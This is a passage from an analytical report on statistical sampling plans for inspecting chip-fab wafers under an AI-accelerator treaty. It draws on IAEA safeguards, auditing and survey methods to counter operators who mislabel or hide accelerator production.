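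False alarms would matter in a fab whenever inspectors rely on a measurement such as metal pitch. Suppose they flag a wafer if its pitch is more than three standard errors below the declared value, a threshold that IAEA inspectors use for nuclear material. If errors are normally distributed, a correctly declared wafer fails about once in 740 measurements, and the chance of at least one false alarm among 303 such wafers is 34%. Inspectors who tested that many each quarter would wrongly accuse an honest operator more than once a year on average, so the agreement should require a second, independent test before anyone calls a wafer mislabelled.

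### When inspectors fail to recognise what they select

So far, the identification probability has been 100%. If it is q instead, a mislabelled wafer's chance of being selected and recognised falls from n/N to qn/N. Inspectors have to divide the formula's answer by q to get the same protection:

n = N(1 − β^(v/M)) / q

| Identification probability in every stratum | Detection probability with 303 wafers | Wafers needed for 90% |
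|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 303 |
| 80% | 84% | 379 |
| 50% | 69% | 604 |

The probability that inspectors recognise an undeclared wafer when they select it is unlikely to be the same in every stratum. If they recognise only half of the undeclared accelerator wafers that they select among the declared ones, and don't adjust the sample size, the operator will hide its wafers in that stratum and face a detection probability of 69%. To restore 90%, inspectors need to examine 115 declared accelerator wafers instead of 58, which brings the total sample across all strata to 360.

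Dividing by q works only if inspectors have an independent chance of recognising each wafer. They would not have this if the reference design were misleading, as it was in the Sophgo case.

Inspectors also need to know q, and they should measure it rather than assume it. *Stochastic Approaches for Calculating and Aggregating Detection Probabilities for Nuclear Material Diversion* (2021) calculated detection probabilities for nuclear fuel from readings taken with a handheld type of gamma-ray instrument as plates were removed from research-reactor fuel elements. It then compared them with the probabilities given by the usual assumption of normally distributed errors. A fab inspectorate could run a similar trial by mixing wafers with known false labels into its laboratory's work and counting how many the technicians catch.

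Nuclear operators can make identification harder by taking a little material from many items, so that each loss is hard to tell from measurement error. A fab operator could do something roughly similar, because a scanner can print different patterns on different parts of a wafer. Putting accelerators on half of each wafer and phone processors on the other half would spread the accelerators over 800 wafers instead of 400. Inspectors who look at the whole wafer should notice immediately. Even if they take apart only one randomly chosen die per wafer, they have a 50% chance of picking an accelerator from each mixed wafer they sample. Because there are twice as many wafers to find, the overall detection probability stays at about 90%, but it falls to zero if the operator chooses the die.

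Detection is also weaker when wafers within a stratum differ in weight. The IAEA's formula assumes that every item in a stratum holds the same amount of material. *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous* (Jaech and Donoho, 1989) and *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* (Norman, Krieger and Burr, 2017) examine what happens when this is false. In the 2017 paper's model, the operator empties as few items as it can, so it has reason to prefer the fullest ones. A fab operator would likewise choose the wafers with the highest weight. If 0.6 is only the average weight of the 5 nm stratum and some of its wafers could carry accelerators worth 0.8, the operator needs 500 of those instead of 667, which lowers the detection probability in that stratum from 91% to 83%. Inspectors should therefore use the highest plausible weight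 in a stratum instead of the average.

### What happens when nuclear inspectors add up the strata

The IAEA forms its strata for much the same reasons a fab inspectorate would. According to a 2021 study by Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, inspectors group items with similar physical and chemical characteristics, so that the items in each stratum contain similar amounts of material and suit the same instruments. They separate large items from small ones, and uniform material from mixed material. In a fab, node family roughly corresponds to the amount of material, because it determines the value weight, and die size corresponds to the choice of instrument.

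Inspectors then plan a sample for each stratum, usually to detect the loss of one significant quantity (the IAEA's unit for the detection goal, 8 kg for plutonium) from that stratum alone. *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards*, by Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, calculates how much the worst-case detection probability falls when an operator can combine smaller amounts from several strata. Under the simple formula it should not fall, but it did in both of the paper's examples.

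The first is an invented but realistic uranium enrichment plant with 700 cylinders of depleted uranium, 500 of enriched and 600 of natural. Inspectors measure a few dozen cylinders of each kind, by up to three methods. An operator that uses only one stratum has the lowest probability of detection, 13.2%, with natural uranium. An operator that combines strata can lower this to 11.2% by taking 80% of the goal from the enriched cylinders and 20% from the depleted ones. Strengthening inspection of the natural uranium, the weakest single stratum, would not make this combination easier to detect.

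The main reason is that the material comes in large units. One enriched cylinder holds 60 kg of uranium-235, and the goal is 75 kg. By nearly emptying one cylinder, the operator gets 80% of what it needs with an 8.8% chance of detection, since inspectors measure 44 of the 500 cylinders. To get the last 15 kg from the same stratum, it would have to falsify at least one more cylinder, which adds far more risk than taking the rest from depleted uranium, where the chance of detection is only 2.6%.

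In the second example, four strata of plutonium contain between 7 and 94 items each. The lowest detection probability is 90.8% if the operator diverts material from a single stratum and 84.6% if the operator diverts it from a combination of strata. The true minimum could be lower, because the method tests only a grid of possible amounts and can miss a split between grid points that is harder to detect.

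The small strata are a large part of the explanation here. One of them has 23 items of about 0.4 kg, so an operator has to empty at least 20 of them to get 8 kg. If inspectors check three items and recognise every empty one, the operator escapes detection only if they pick the three full ones, a chance of 1 in 1,771. If it empties only 10 items, for half the goal, its chance of escaping is 16%. The simple formula would put that at about 2%, the square root of 1 in 1,771. An operator can exploit this difference by taking modest amounts from several strata.

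A fab that sampled by the equalising formula would be much less exposed to either effect. Each wafer is at most 1/400 of the goal quantity, so having to count in whole wafers hardly matters, and most strata have thousands of wafers. In the example fab, the detection probability falls by only a tenth of a percentage point when the operator switches from hiding in the best single stratum to hiding in the best mix of strata. For fabs, the plutonium result is mainly a reason not to split output into very small strata and plan each one separately with an exact formula.

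Bevill and colleagues solved the problem in two ways. The first tried every combination on the grid, 810,000 of them for the uranium plant, and took 15 seconds. The second merged the strata two at a time, discarded any combination that was riskier than another without yielding more material, and found the same answer in under 0.3 seconds. They suggest that inspectors could also use such calculations to reallocate a fixed budget among strata, or to find the cheapest samples that reach a required worst-case figure. Annadevula and Aghara (2022), in *Extension of stratum level stochastic model to compute facility level detection probability*, have since developed algorithms that calculate the figure for a whole facility directly, without first working out a curve for each stratum. A fab inspectorate with unequal identification probabilities and a few small strata could check its plan with the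 same kind of calculation.

### What inspectors can claim when they find nothing

Most inspections will find no mislabelled wafers. Avenhaus and Canty consider certifying legal behaviour as important as detecting violations, especially in international affairs, so the wording of a clean report matters.

After a clean sample of 303 wafers, inspectors can say that if the operator had mislabelled 400 reference wafers' worth of output, they would have had at least a 90% chance of finding some of it. This doesn't mean there is a 90% chance that the operator complied, because that also depends on how likely a violation was to begin with. If inspectors initially thought there was a 20% chance that the operator had hidden exactly the goal quantity and an 80% chance that it had hidden nothing, a clean sample lowers the 20% to 2.4%. If they started at 50%, it lowers it to 9%.

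A clean sample is also much weaker evidence against smaller violations. The chance of missing an amount m is about β^(m/M), so inspectors would miss 200 reference wafers 32% of the time and 100 reference wafers 56% of the time. An operator that made 100 a quarter would have a 0.56⁴, or 10%, chance of escaping detection for a whole year, the same as if it had made all 400 in one quarter. The goal quantity therefore works as a cumulative limit, provided inspectors keep sampling at the same rate.

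Inspectors may prefer to report an upper limit on how much could be hidden, and that limit depends heavily on the method used. *Inference about binary populations from stratified samples* compares three methods for counts of items, which also work with value weights. The simplest, by Wright, calculates a limit for each stratum and adds them up. For the example fab, this gives a 90% upper limit of about 3,000 reference wafers, which is high because the method allows for bad luck in all five strata at once. A method by Wendell and Schmee finds the largest total compatible with the sample under any split among the strata. When inspectors have found nothing, this amounts to multiplying the chances of a miss, as in the detection model, and the limit is just under 400.

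Searching every possible split quickly becomes impractical, since 300 mislabelled items can be divided among ten strata of 400 in about 6 × 10¹⁶ ways. The chapter's method avoids the search by placing the mislabelled items one at a time, always in the stratum where the next one is easiest to explain away. But it combines the strata more cautiously and would put the limit for the example fab at about 1,400. For a clean sample, the inspectorate should therefore multiply together the strata's chances of a miss and state the limit in reference wafers. The same result in plain wafers would sound alarming, because an operator that used only the oldest nodes could have mislabelled nearly 4,000 of them.

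## How much more heavily should the most valuable strata be sampled?

The equalising allocation already samples the most valuable wafers more heavily. In the example fab, inspectors examine 1 in 173 of the other 3 nm products and 1 in 1,714 wafers on the oldest nodes, a tenfold difference that comes entirely from the value weights. Moving samples from other 3 nm products to wafers declared as accelerators makes hidden production easier, even though accelerators are what the treaty limits.

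### Value comes from the process flow

A nuclear inspector can take an item's sampling weight from the declaration, because a state can remove at most 20 kg of uranium from a container that it declared to hold 20 kg. A fab's declaration gives no such limit. A wafer declared as phone processors carries no accelerators on paper, so its sampling weight has to be the accelerator capability that the operator could have put on it instead, which depends on what the process flow could have made.

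All the 3 nm wafers in the example fab therefore have a weight of 1. An operator that loads accelerator masks gets about 60 large dies per wafer, whether it declares the lot as phone processors, networking chips or accelerators, so value alone is no reason to sample one of these labels more heavily than another. Doubling the sampling fraction for declared accelerators because they matter most would count the same value twice, since the weight of 1 already includes it.

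Other differences, such as a lower identification probability among declared accelerators, can still justify unequal sampling within a flow.

### Building a weight

To build a weight, inspectors estimate how many working accelerators a wafer could supply and how capable each would be:

capability per wafer = (dies per wafer ÷ dies per accelerator) × die yield × packaging yield × performance per accelerator

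The weight is this figure divided by the reference wafer's figure. Die yield is the share of dies that work, and packaging yield is the share of packages that survive assembly.

The research organisation Epoch AI uses much the same calculation in reverse to estimate how many wafers chip designers consume. It puts die yields on advanced nodes at 50% to 85%, with larger dies yielding less. For Nvidia's B200, which joins two dies of about 800 square millimetres each, made on a 4 nm process, Epoch AI assumes a die yield between 40% and 70% and a packaging yield between 65% and 95%. Epoch AI notes that such inputs are estimates because the companies don't disclose them.

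Nvidia's Rubin, which joins two large dies made on TSMC's N3P process, is a reasonable choice for the 3 nm reference. With 60 dies per wafer, a die yield of 60% and a packaging yield of 90%, one wafer supplies about 16 Rubin chips, and the goal quantity of 400 wafers would supply about 6,500.

Each Rubin performs 17.5 PFLOPS (quadrillion operations a second) on 8-bit numbers, according to Tom's Hardware. That is nearly nine times the rate of an H100, the Nvidia accelerator that went on sale in 2022, so the hidden chips would match about 57,000 H100s on this measure. TrendForce's *TSMC's 3nm Reportedly to Overtake 5nm as Top Revenue Node in 2H26* (2026) cites a forecast that TSMC would start 180,000 3 nm wafers a month by early in the fourth quarter of 2026. At that rate, the hidden chips' 400 wafers would still be less than 0.1% of three months' starts.

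Estimates made from actual production plans can be much lower. Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026), in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, calculate that moving a quarter of 2026's 437,000 smartphone wafers at 3 nm to AI would allow about 0.7 million more Rubin chips, or about 6 per wafer. Their figure of 1.5 million for Google's TPU v7 accelerator comes to about 14 per wafer. Part of the gap for Rubin may come from the processors and network switches that accompany it, which also use 3 nm wafers. An error of this size matters a great deal for choosing the goal quantity but less for the weights, because an error that affects every node equally cancels out when inspectors divide by the reference wafer.

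The choice of performance measure does not cancel out. The next table compares older nodes with 3 nm, assuming equal yields.

| Measure | 5 nm class (Nvidia Blackwell) | 7 nm class (Huawei Ascend 950) |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 4-bit arithmetic per wafer | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| Nvidia's headline claim for running AI models | 0.20 | |

The 5 nm transistor figure comes from Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Rubin GPU Packs 336 Billion Transistors*, which gives Rubin about 62% more transistors than the latest Blackwell chip. The 7 nm figure comes from Epoch AI's estimates of transistor density, which are 113 million per square millimetre on N+3, SMIC's leading process, and 224 million on N3P.

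The arithmetic figures use NVIDIA's specification of 35 PFLOPS for Rubin and Epoch AI's figures of 13.5 for the Blackwell B300 and 2 for the Ascend 950. The Ascend has two dies of only about 400 square millimetres each, so a wafer holds enough for about 71 chips, compared with 30 for Rubin. The last row uses Wccftech's figure of a fivefold gain for Rubin over Blackwell. Tom's Hardware lists that figure as including sparsity, a technique that skips some calculations.

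The 5 nm weight could therefore be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6. Transistor count is the better measure, because the weight should reflect the best accelerator that a flow could make. Rubin's large lead in 4-bit arithmetic probably comes as much from Nvidia's design choices as from the node, and an operator cheating at 5 nm could make some of the same choices. In 16-bit arithmetic, Rubin performs 4 PFLOPS and Blackwell, by commonly quoted figures, 2.25 to 2.5, so the ratio is again about 0.6.

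Inspectors should then adjust for yield, since older processes have usually had more time to improve. If 70% of large dies worked at 5 nm and 60% at 3 nm, the 5 nm weight would rise from 0.62 to 0.72.

### Why 7 nm wafers still count

The example fab has no 7 nm stratum, but an inspectorate would find 7 nm wafers at other fabs. These wafers matter despite their low weight of 0.14, because Huawei's Ascend accelerators, China's leading AI chips, depend on 7 nm-class processes. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 H100s. Some of these contain dies that TSMC made earlier, but *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, by Patel and colleagues, reported that SMIC had already run tens of thousands of wafers of Ascend dies by October 2024.

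A large programme needs only a small share of 7 nm capacity. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) conservatively puts SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, and says that a single-digit percentage of its allocation could produce more than a million Ascend dies. As a rough check, five per cent of that capacity is 27,000 wafers a year. At 80 dies per wafer and an assumed yield of 50 per cent, that makes about 1.1 million dies. The report also says that SMIC gave most of its capacity to other chips because small phone processors made better business sense. An operator hiding accelerators at 7 nm would therefore have plenty of ordinary wafers to hide them among.

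SMIC's 7 nm-class process produces substantially fewer good dies per wafer than TSMC's equivalent nodes, according to Tom's Hardware. That would justify a lower weight at SMIC for now. But yields tend to rise as a process matures, so a weight based on today's yield could become too low without any visible change to the process flow.

For a stratum of 10,000 wafers at 7 nm, the equalising formula gives 9 samples if the weight is 0.14 and 29 if it is 0.5. Inspectors could settle an argument about the right weight by examining the 20 extra wafers.

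### Dies without memory or packaging

A hidden die is useless until somebody packages it, usually with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Packaging capacity and HBM were both scarcer than advanced wafers in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used about 90% of the world's HBM by value that year and 87% of TSMC's capacity for CoWoS, the packaging process that joins large dies to HBM. They used only about 10% of advanced wafers, or about 12% in a separate Epoch AI estimate. One could argue that inspectors should reduce the value weights because of this scarcity.

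If the shortage affects every node equally, reducing the weights changes the size of the sample but not how inspectors should divide it among the strata, because halving every weight has the same effect as doubling the goal quantity. The division changes only if hidden dies from one node are easier to finish than those from another.

A violation of this size would also need very little memory. The 6,500 Rubin chips would need 288 gigabytes of HBM each, or about $28 million in total at about $15 per gigabyte, the price Epoch AI uses for the B200's memory. That is less than 0.1% of the $35 billion HBM market in 2025. Rubin's newer memory may cost more, but not enough to change the conclusion. Epoch AI's figures also imply that Nvidia got about 12 chips from each CoWoS wafer in 2025. At that rate, packaging the hidden chips would take about 540 wafers, less than 1% of one month's capacity at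 the end of that year. An operator might struggle to buy the memory and packaging secretly, but it would not need a large share of the supply of either.

The main bottleneck can also change. By March 2026, Chiam and colleagues considered 3 nm wafers the main limit on accelerator production, with CoWoS constraints easing and other packaging firms able to take some of the work. If inspectors had reduced a stratum's sampling weight in 2025 because packaging was scarce, that weight would already have been out of date.

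Hidden dies can be stored until high-bandwidth memory (HBM) becomes available. Huawei drew on its stock of TSMC-made dies through 2024 and 2025, according to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make more dies in 2025 than Huawei had the HBM to use, so the surplus could be stored too.

Operators can also design accelerators that don't use HBM. Epoch AI includes 750,000 Ascend 950PR chips in its estimate for 2026 and thinks they use a slower kind of memory. The 950PR is a less useful accelerator than the HBM version, with the same computing die but only 40% of the memory bandwidth. It is suited to the early stage of answering a query, when the chip processes the user's input.

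Monitoring HBM makers and packaging plants is a good idea because it gives inspectors a second chance to detect hidden dies. They should count that chance separately, without changing the fab's sampling weights.

### What happens if declared accelerators get half the sample

Suppose inspectors instead take 152 of their 303 wafers from the declared accelerators and divide the other 151 among the remaining strata in proportion to wafer counts. The next table compares this plan with the equalising allocation, using the exact formula for 400 hidden reference wafers.

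| Where the operator hides | Equalising sample | Detection | Accelerator-heavy sample | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared 3 nm accelerators | 58 | 90.7% | 152 | 99.8% |
| Other 3 nm products | 173 | 90.3% | 65 | 58.2% |
| 3 nm engineering lots | 6 | 95.4% | 2 | 64.0% |
| 5 nm products | 52 | 90.6% | 32 | 76.7% |
| 16 nm and older | 14 | 92.2% | 52 | over 99.9% |

Inspectors gain nine percentage points in a stratum where they were already likely to succeed and lose 32 among the phone processors. An operator that knows the plan will record its accelerators as phone processors, and inspectors will detect them only about 58% of the time. Allocating the other 151 wafers by the equalising formula would raise that probability to only about 76%.

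The extra samples are also poorly placed to find hidden production. If inspectors track AI chips as Koopmanschap and Barten propose, an operator that recorded 400 extra wafers as declared accelerators would add about 24,000 dies to the tracked total and use up part of its production cap. To gain anything, it would have to keep working dies out of the count.

The easiest way to divert working dies would be to report them as defective. The example fab's 10,000 declared accelerator wafers carry about 600,000 dies, of which 360,000 work at a 60% yield. By reporting a yield of 57.6%, the operator could take 14,400 working dies, the same number that 400 hidden wafers would supply. Outsiders could not tell this from an honest figure, because Epoch AI's range for the B200's yield spans 30 percentage points. Examining more wafers would not help, because every die on them would match the declared design.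 Inspectors would need to count the rejected dies, retest some of them and watch the operator destroy the rest.

A design swap is more plausible among declared accelerators. If a treaty allows only approved accelerators, perhaps with built-in limits on their use, an operator could print an unapproved design on wafers it declares as the approved one. The dies could be the same size, and every count would balance. The chips would enter monitored data centres without the limits inspectors think they have.

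An operator who swaps one design for another gains the difference in value between them, which may be more or less than the value of an extra accelerator. Swaps therefore need their own goal quantity. If treaty parties wanted a 90% chance of detecting 150 swapped wafers in a quarter, inspectors would need 153 samples from the declared accelerators, about half as many as the original plan's total of 303. They would have to add 95 wafers to the plan rather than take them from other strata, which would raise the total to 398. They might save some of this work by checking the masks loaded in the scanners.

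It is also reasonable to take most of the samples from declared accelerators in a fab that makes little else. Chiam and colleagues expect AI to take just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026 and 86% in 2027, counting the processors and network chips that support accelerators. If declared accelerators made up 86% of the example fab's 40,000 production wafers at 3 nm, the equalising formula would take 198 samples from them and 33 from the other products. The sampling fraction would be the same for both, so the declared accelerators would get more samples only because there were more of them.

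### When a weight is wrong

The weights are estimates, so inspectors should check how much protection they lose if one is wrong. The 5 nm stratum is a good test, because the measures above give it widely different weights.

| Assumed 5 nm weight | Wafers examined | Detection if the true weight is 0.6 | Detection if the true weight is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 18 | 55.9% | 38.5% |
| 0.6 | 52 | 90.6% | 75.5% |
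| 0.8 | 69 | 95.7% | 84.6% |
| 1 | 87 | 98.1% | 90.5% |

If the example fab's assumed weight is 0.6 but the true weight is 1, detection falls from about 90% to about 75%, because the operator needs only 400 wafers instead of 667. The chance of a miss is roughly β raised to the ratio of the assumed weight to the true weight, which here is 0.1 to the power of 0.6, or 25%. A weight that is 10% too low reduces detection only from 90% to about 87%.

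Setting the weight too high is much less harmful. If inspectors use 1 when the true figure is 0.6, they examine 35 more wafers than they need to, about 12% of the sample. No stratum loses protection if they add these wafers to the plan. Inspectors should therefore round the weight up when the evidence is unclear.

One objection is that states would negotiate the weights. A state whose fabs mostly run 5 nm would argue for a weight of 0.2 and could cite Nvidia's marketing. If it succeeded, inspectors would examine 18 wafers from the stratum and have a 56% chance of detecting a violation there, even if the correct weight was 0.6.

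Negotiators could limit this bargaining by agreeing on a measure instead of a list of numbers. The treaty could define the weight by transistor density, adjusted for yield, and require a technical body to update it every year. Inspectors can check density on the wafers they sample. If the parties can't agree on a measure, they could give every node at 7 nm and below a weight of 1. This would end the argument and raise the example fab's total sample from 303 to 338, which seems a modest increase.

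Letting the operator know the weights does no harm by itself, because the equalising allocation already assumes that it knows every sample size. The danger is that the operator knows more than inspectors do about what its fab can make. If its engineers have designed a 5 nm accelerator that makes a wafer worth 0.9, and inspectors still use 0.6, the chance of detection falls to about 78%. The operator will look for the stratum with the highest ratio of true to official weight, so inspectors should leave the widest margin on nodes where they know least about the best possible design.

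### How auditors sample by value

Financial auditors have a similar problem, because a large false entry matters more than a small one. In monetary-unit sampling, they sample individual dollars from an account, then examine the whole invoice that contains each selected dollar. An invoice for $10,000 is therefore ten times as likely to be selected as one for $1,000.

If auditors expect no errors, they usually set the sample size by multiplying the account's recorded value by a confidence factor and dividing by the largest error they will tolerate. The factor is ln(1/β), or about 2.3 for 90% confidence. The same calculation, with reference wafers in place of dollars, gave the total of about 300 for the equalising allocation.

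To draw its sample, an inspectorate could list all the wafers, keep a running total of their weights, pick a random starting point and take the wafer at every 173rd unit of that total. This selects about 1 in 173 wafers at 3 nm, 1 in 288 at 5 nm and 1 in 1,730 on the oldest nodes. Each wafer can also have its own weight, so inspectors could deal with a mixed stratum without splitting it.

Sampling at a fixed interval is risky if the operator controls the order of the list. The operator could place mislabelled wafers exactly 173 positions apart, so that most starting points miss all of them. Among the other 3 nm products, all 400 mislabelled wafers could fit into three such sequences, and inspectors would have less than a 2% chance of detecting any. If inspectors instead choose one wafer at random from each block of 173, the detection probability returns to 90%.

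One important difference between the two kinds of sampling is that auditors use the method mainly to detect overstatement. An invoice recorded at $100 can be overstated by at most $100, so the recorded value limits the possible error. The method is weak against understatement, because an item recorded at too low a value is less likely to be selected, and one recorded at zero is never selected.

Labelling an accelerator wafer as a phone processor wafer understates accelerator output, because the record shows no accelerators where there are about 60 large dies. If inspectors weighted wafers by declared accelerator output, they would never select a wafer declared as phone processors. They have to weight wafers by the capability of the process flow instead.

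### A guaranteed minimum and targeted checks

Auditors examine entries that look strange in addition to their random sample. Fab inspectors will have suspicions too, from a customer's warning signs, an unexplained number of exposures or an informant. If they can inspect only 303 wafers, any targeted check reduces the random sample, but they can calculate how much protection they give up.

Lowering the guaranteed detection probability from 90% to 80% multiplies the random sample by ln 5 / ln 10, or about 0.7. The inspectors then need about 212 wafers for the guarantee and have about 91 left for targeted checks. (Rounding up in every stratum raises the 212 to 214.)

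Suppose inspectors suspect 2,000 of the other 3 nm wafers and, if they are right, all 400 mislabelled wafers are among them. One in five of the suspected wafers would then be mislabelled, so examining 24 of them gives a 99.5% chance of finding at least one that is mislabelled. If the suspicion is wrong, inspectors have only the guaranteed minimum. The last column of the next table shows how often the suspicion must be correct for the combined plan to outperform a purely random one on average.

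| Guaranteed detection | Random sample | Left for targeted checks | Suspicion must be correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 279 | 24 | 17% of the time |
| 85% | 250 | 53 | 33% of the time |
| 80% | 212 | 91 | 50% of the time |
| 50% | 91 | 212 | 80% of the time |

A small reserve for targeted checks is therefore worthwhile if leads are correct about one time in six, since it lets inspectors follow one lead thoroughly while lowering the guarantee by only two percentage points. An 80% guarantee with 91 targeted wafers is harder to justify when there is only one lead, because most of those wafers add almost nothing. It makes more sense when inspectors have three or four separate leads that are unlikely to all be wrong.

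These averages assume that the operator doesn't influence what inspectors find suspicious. An operator that knows the warning signs can avoid them, or create a few odd but innocent orders to use up the targeted checks. Inspectors also can't learn from experience how often their suspicions are correct if they almost never find a violation. It is therefore safer to start with a guarantee of 85% or more and lower it only when there is strong evidence from outside the fab.

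Inspectors should draw the random sample before they choose the targeted wafers, and should count only the random sample towards the guarantee. They can publish the guaranteed minimum and the size of the reserve, but they should keep the targets secret until they collect the wafers.

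## How many strata are worth having, and what happens when lots sit in the wrong one?

A large chipmaker's declared output could be divided into far more strata than inspectors can use. TSMC's 305 technologies and 534 customers form more than 160,000 combinations. If each of its 12,682 products is made with one technology for one customer, at least 92% of those combinations contain no wafers. Many of the others would contain only a few lots, and each would need at least one sample.

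Splitting a stratum can increase the number of wafers inspectors sample, because they round up to a whole wafer in each new stratum. For the 30,000 wafers of other 3 nm products in the example fab, the equalising formula gives a sample of 172.2 wafers, which rounds up to 173. If inspectors split the stratum into 60 products of 500 wafers, each needs 2.87, which rounds up to 3, for a total of 180. If they split it into 600 products of 50 wafers, each needs 0.29, which rounds up to 1, for a total of 600.

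The next table extends this to the whole fab. In every row, the inspection guarantees a detection probability of about 90% for the goal quantity of 400 reference wafers. All results for the example fab in this section are calculated.

| Division | Strata | Wafers examined |
|---|---|---|
| None, with every wafer given a weight of 1 | 1 | 460 |
| 3 nm and 5 nm together; older nodes | 2 | 336 |
| 3 nm; 5 nm; older nodes | 3 | 302 |
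| The five strata used so far | 5 | 303 |
| The same, with other 3 nm products split into 60 | 64 | 310 |
| The same, with other 3 nm products split into 600 | 604 | 730 |

The first two boundaries produce all the savings, because they separate wafers with different value weights. A further boundary helps only if it separates wafers that differ in some other way that matters to the search. Declared accelerators are worth putting in their own stratum because the test for a swapped design is slow. A typical fab probably needs between four and ten strata.

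Survey statisticians also get most of their gain in precision from a few good boundaries. In *Sampling Techniques*, Cochran (1977) estimates the total population of 64 American cities from a sample of 24. A simple random sample gives a standard error of about 2.4 million people. Separating the 16 largest cities from the other 48 reduces it to 1.4 million with proportional allocation, and to 1.0 million with 12 cities sampled from each group. Cochran also notes that estimating the variance requires at least two units from every stratum, which would raise the 600 samples above to 1,200.

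### Merging small groups

A group of fewer than about 174 wafers at 3 nm needs less than one sample before rounding. Inspectors should normally merge such a group with others from the same node family that need the same test.

Merging groups with different weights does more harm. Suppose inspectors combine the other 3 nm products with the 5 nm products and use the average weight, 0.87. The formula gives 224 samples, one fewer than the two strata needed separately. But an operator would put its accelerators only on the 3 nm wafers, and the detection probability would fall to about 87%. Jaech and Donoho start their analysis of uneven strata with this kind of case, in which the items' weights cluster around a few values. Inspectors can restore the guarantee by giving the whole merged stratum a weight of 1, but they need 259 samples instead of 225.

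### Placing a boundary

Node families have natural boundaries, but die area is continuous, so inspectors have to choose where to divide it into bands. Bombelli and Sacco describe a rule that Dalenius and Hodges published in the 1950s. Inspectors divide the range of die areas into equal intervals, count the wafers in each, and take the square root of each count. They then add up the roots and place the boundaries so that each band has an equal share of the total.

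Here is the rule applied to invented die areas for the other 3 nm products.

| Die area (mm²) | Wafers | Square root | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 | 14,400 | 120 | 120 |
| 100–200 | 8,100 | 90 | 210 |
| 200–300 | 3,600 | 60 | 270 |
| 300–400 | 1,600 | 40 | 310 |
| 400–500 | 900 | 30 | 340 |
| 500–600 | 900 | 30 | 370 |
| 600–700 | 400 | 20 | 390 |
| 700–800 | 100 | 10 | 400 |

For three bands, the boundaries should fall where the running total is near 133 and 267, at 100 and 300 square millimetres. The rule makes the product of a stratum's size and its spread roughly equal across the three, so Neyman allocation would take about the same number of wafers from each.

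The rule works badly when a few units are far larger than the rest. Statisticians then put those units in a "take-all" stratum and examine every one. In the trade sector that Bombelli and Sacco studied, the algorithm put 324,561 firms in one stratum, with a sample of 229, and gave the firm with the most employees its own stratum. The equivalent in a fab might be a few lots whose records contradict each other.

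The Dalenius–Hodges rule is designed for estimating totals, such as total die area. Inspectors searching for accelerators should instead place the boundary at the largest die area for which a quick look is enough, because larger dies need a different test. They should set it on the low side, because an operator that knows the boundary can design a die just below it.

### Sorting the list instead of adding strata

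Inspectors can spread the sample over products and customers without making either a stratum. They sort the 30,000 other 3 nm wafers by die area, then by product, customer and lot, and take one wafer at random from each successive block of 174. The last block has only 72 wafers, but they still draw a number from 1 to 174 and take no wafer if it is above 72.

This method takes 172 or 173 wafers. Any product with at least 347 consecutive wafers in the list fills at least one whole block, so inspectors will certainly sample it. A simple random sample of 173 would miss about three of the 60 products with 500 wafers each. The empty positions also avoid the rounding problem, because every wafer has exactly a 1 in 174 chance of selection, however small its product.

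The list can safely be sorted by labels that inspectors don't trust. A false product name moves a wafer to another place in the list but doesn't change its chance of selection, and the 90% guarantee holds however the operator arranges its mislabelled wafers.

### When a false label changes the sampling fraction

A false label reduces the chance of detection more when it moves a wafer into a stratum with a lower sampling fraction. The example plan has about a 75% chance of detecting 400 accelerator wafers made at 3 nm if the operator records them as 5 nm, but only about a 21% chance if the operator records them as 16 nm or older.

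Honest mistakes cause the same problem in surveys. *Survey design and analysis considerations when utilizing misclassified sampling strata* concerns a survey that over-sampled ethnic minorities using strata from health records known to be inaccurate. Errors in such records go in both directions, whereas an operator's false labels would all move lots into strata where they are less likely to be selected.

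One of the survey plans in *Some Stratified Sampling Plans in Replicated Designs* (1959), by the statistician W. Edwards Deming, offers a remedy. The survey team draws the sample first, classifies only the selected units, and then discards some from the over-represented strata to reach the desired proportions.

Inspectors could adapt this by selecting wafers from every stratum at the 3 nm rate, whatever node the operator declared. They would take 87 wafers from the 5 nm stratum instead of 52, and 138 from the oldest nodes instead of 14. All 225 would get a classification check, which confirms only the node family. Inspectors would then choose 52 of the 87 and 14 of the 138 at random for the full examination. A 3 nm wafer recorded as 28 nm would have the same chance of selection as any other 3 nm wafer, and a cross-section would show that it was in the wrong stratum. This would restore the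 detection probability to 90%.

The check adds 159 wafers to the plan. At four hours per cross-section (an invented figure), they would take about 640 hours of laboratory work, compared with 3,180 hours if each needed a twenty-hour teardown. If the check recognises only 80% of misplaced wafers, the oldest nodes need 173 checks instead of 138. The exposure count provides a second safeguard, but inspectors would no longer depend on it.

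Unequal sampling fractions are therefore safe only across a boundary that inspectors can check quickly on many wafers. The boundary between 3 nm and the oldest nodes should qualify. The one between 3 nm and 5 nm takes a more careful measurement, and if that proves too slow, inspectors can give both families a weight of 1 and examine 336 wafers in total. A boundary based on customer names can't qualify, because nothing on the wafer confirms them.

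One misplaced wafer can also distort an estimate. Business statisticians call misclassified records "stratum jumpers", and *Estimation of Domain Means from Business Surveys* (2021) warns that they can contribute to extreme variation in sample weights. If 1 of the 14 wafers sampled from the oldest nodes were 3 nm, scaling up would suggest 1,714 misplaced wafers, when the true number might be 25. Inspectors should treat such a wafer as proof of a false record and examine the rest of the lot and product before estimating anything.

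### Lots that don't fit the strata

Many lots in a fab's output do not follow the normal route from order to shipment. The agreement should settle in advance how to treat them, because any lot without a rule is a possible hiding place.

| Kind of lot | Stratum | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering and qualification lots | Their own, within the node family | Full sampling rate, even for lots that stop early |
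| Urgent lots | Same as ordinary lots on that flow | No exemption from selection |
| Wafers shared by several customers | Set by node family and the largest die on the wafer | A reference for every design on the wafer |
| Split or merged lots | Set separately for each wafer | Every wafer keeps its original number |
| Reworked lots | Unchanged | The log names the wafers that the fab reworked |
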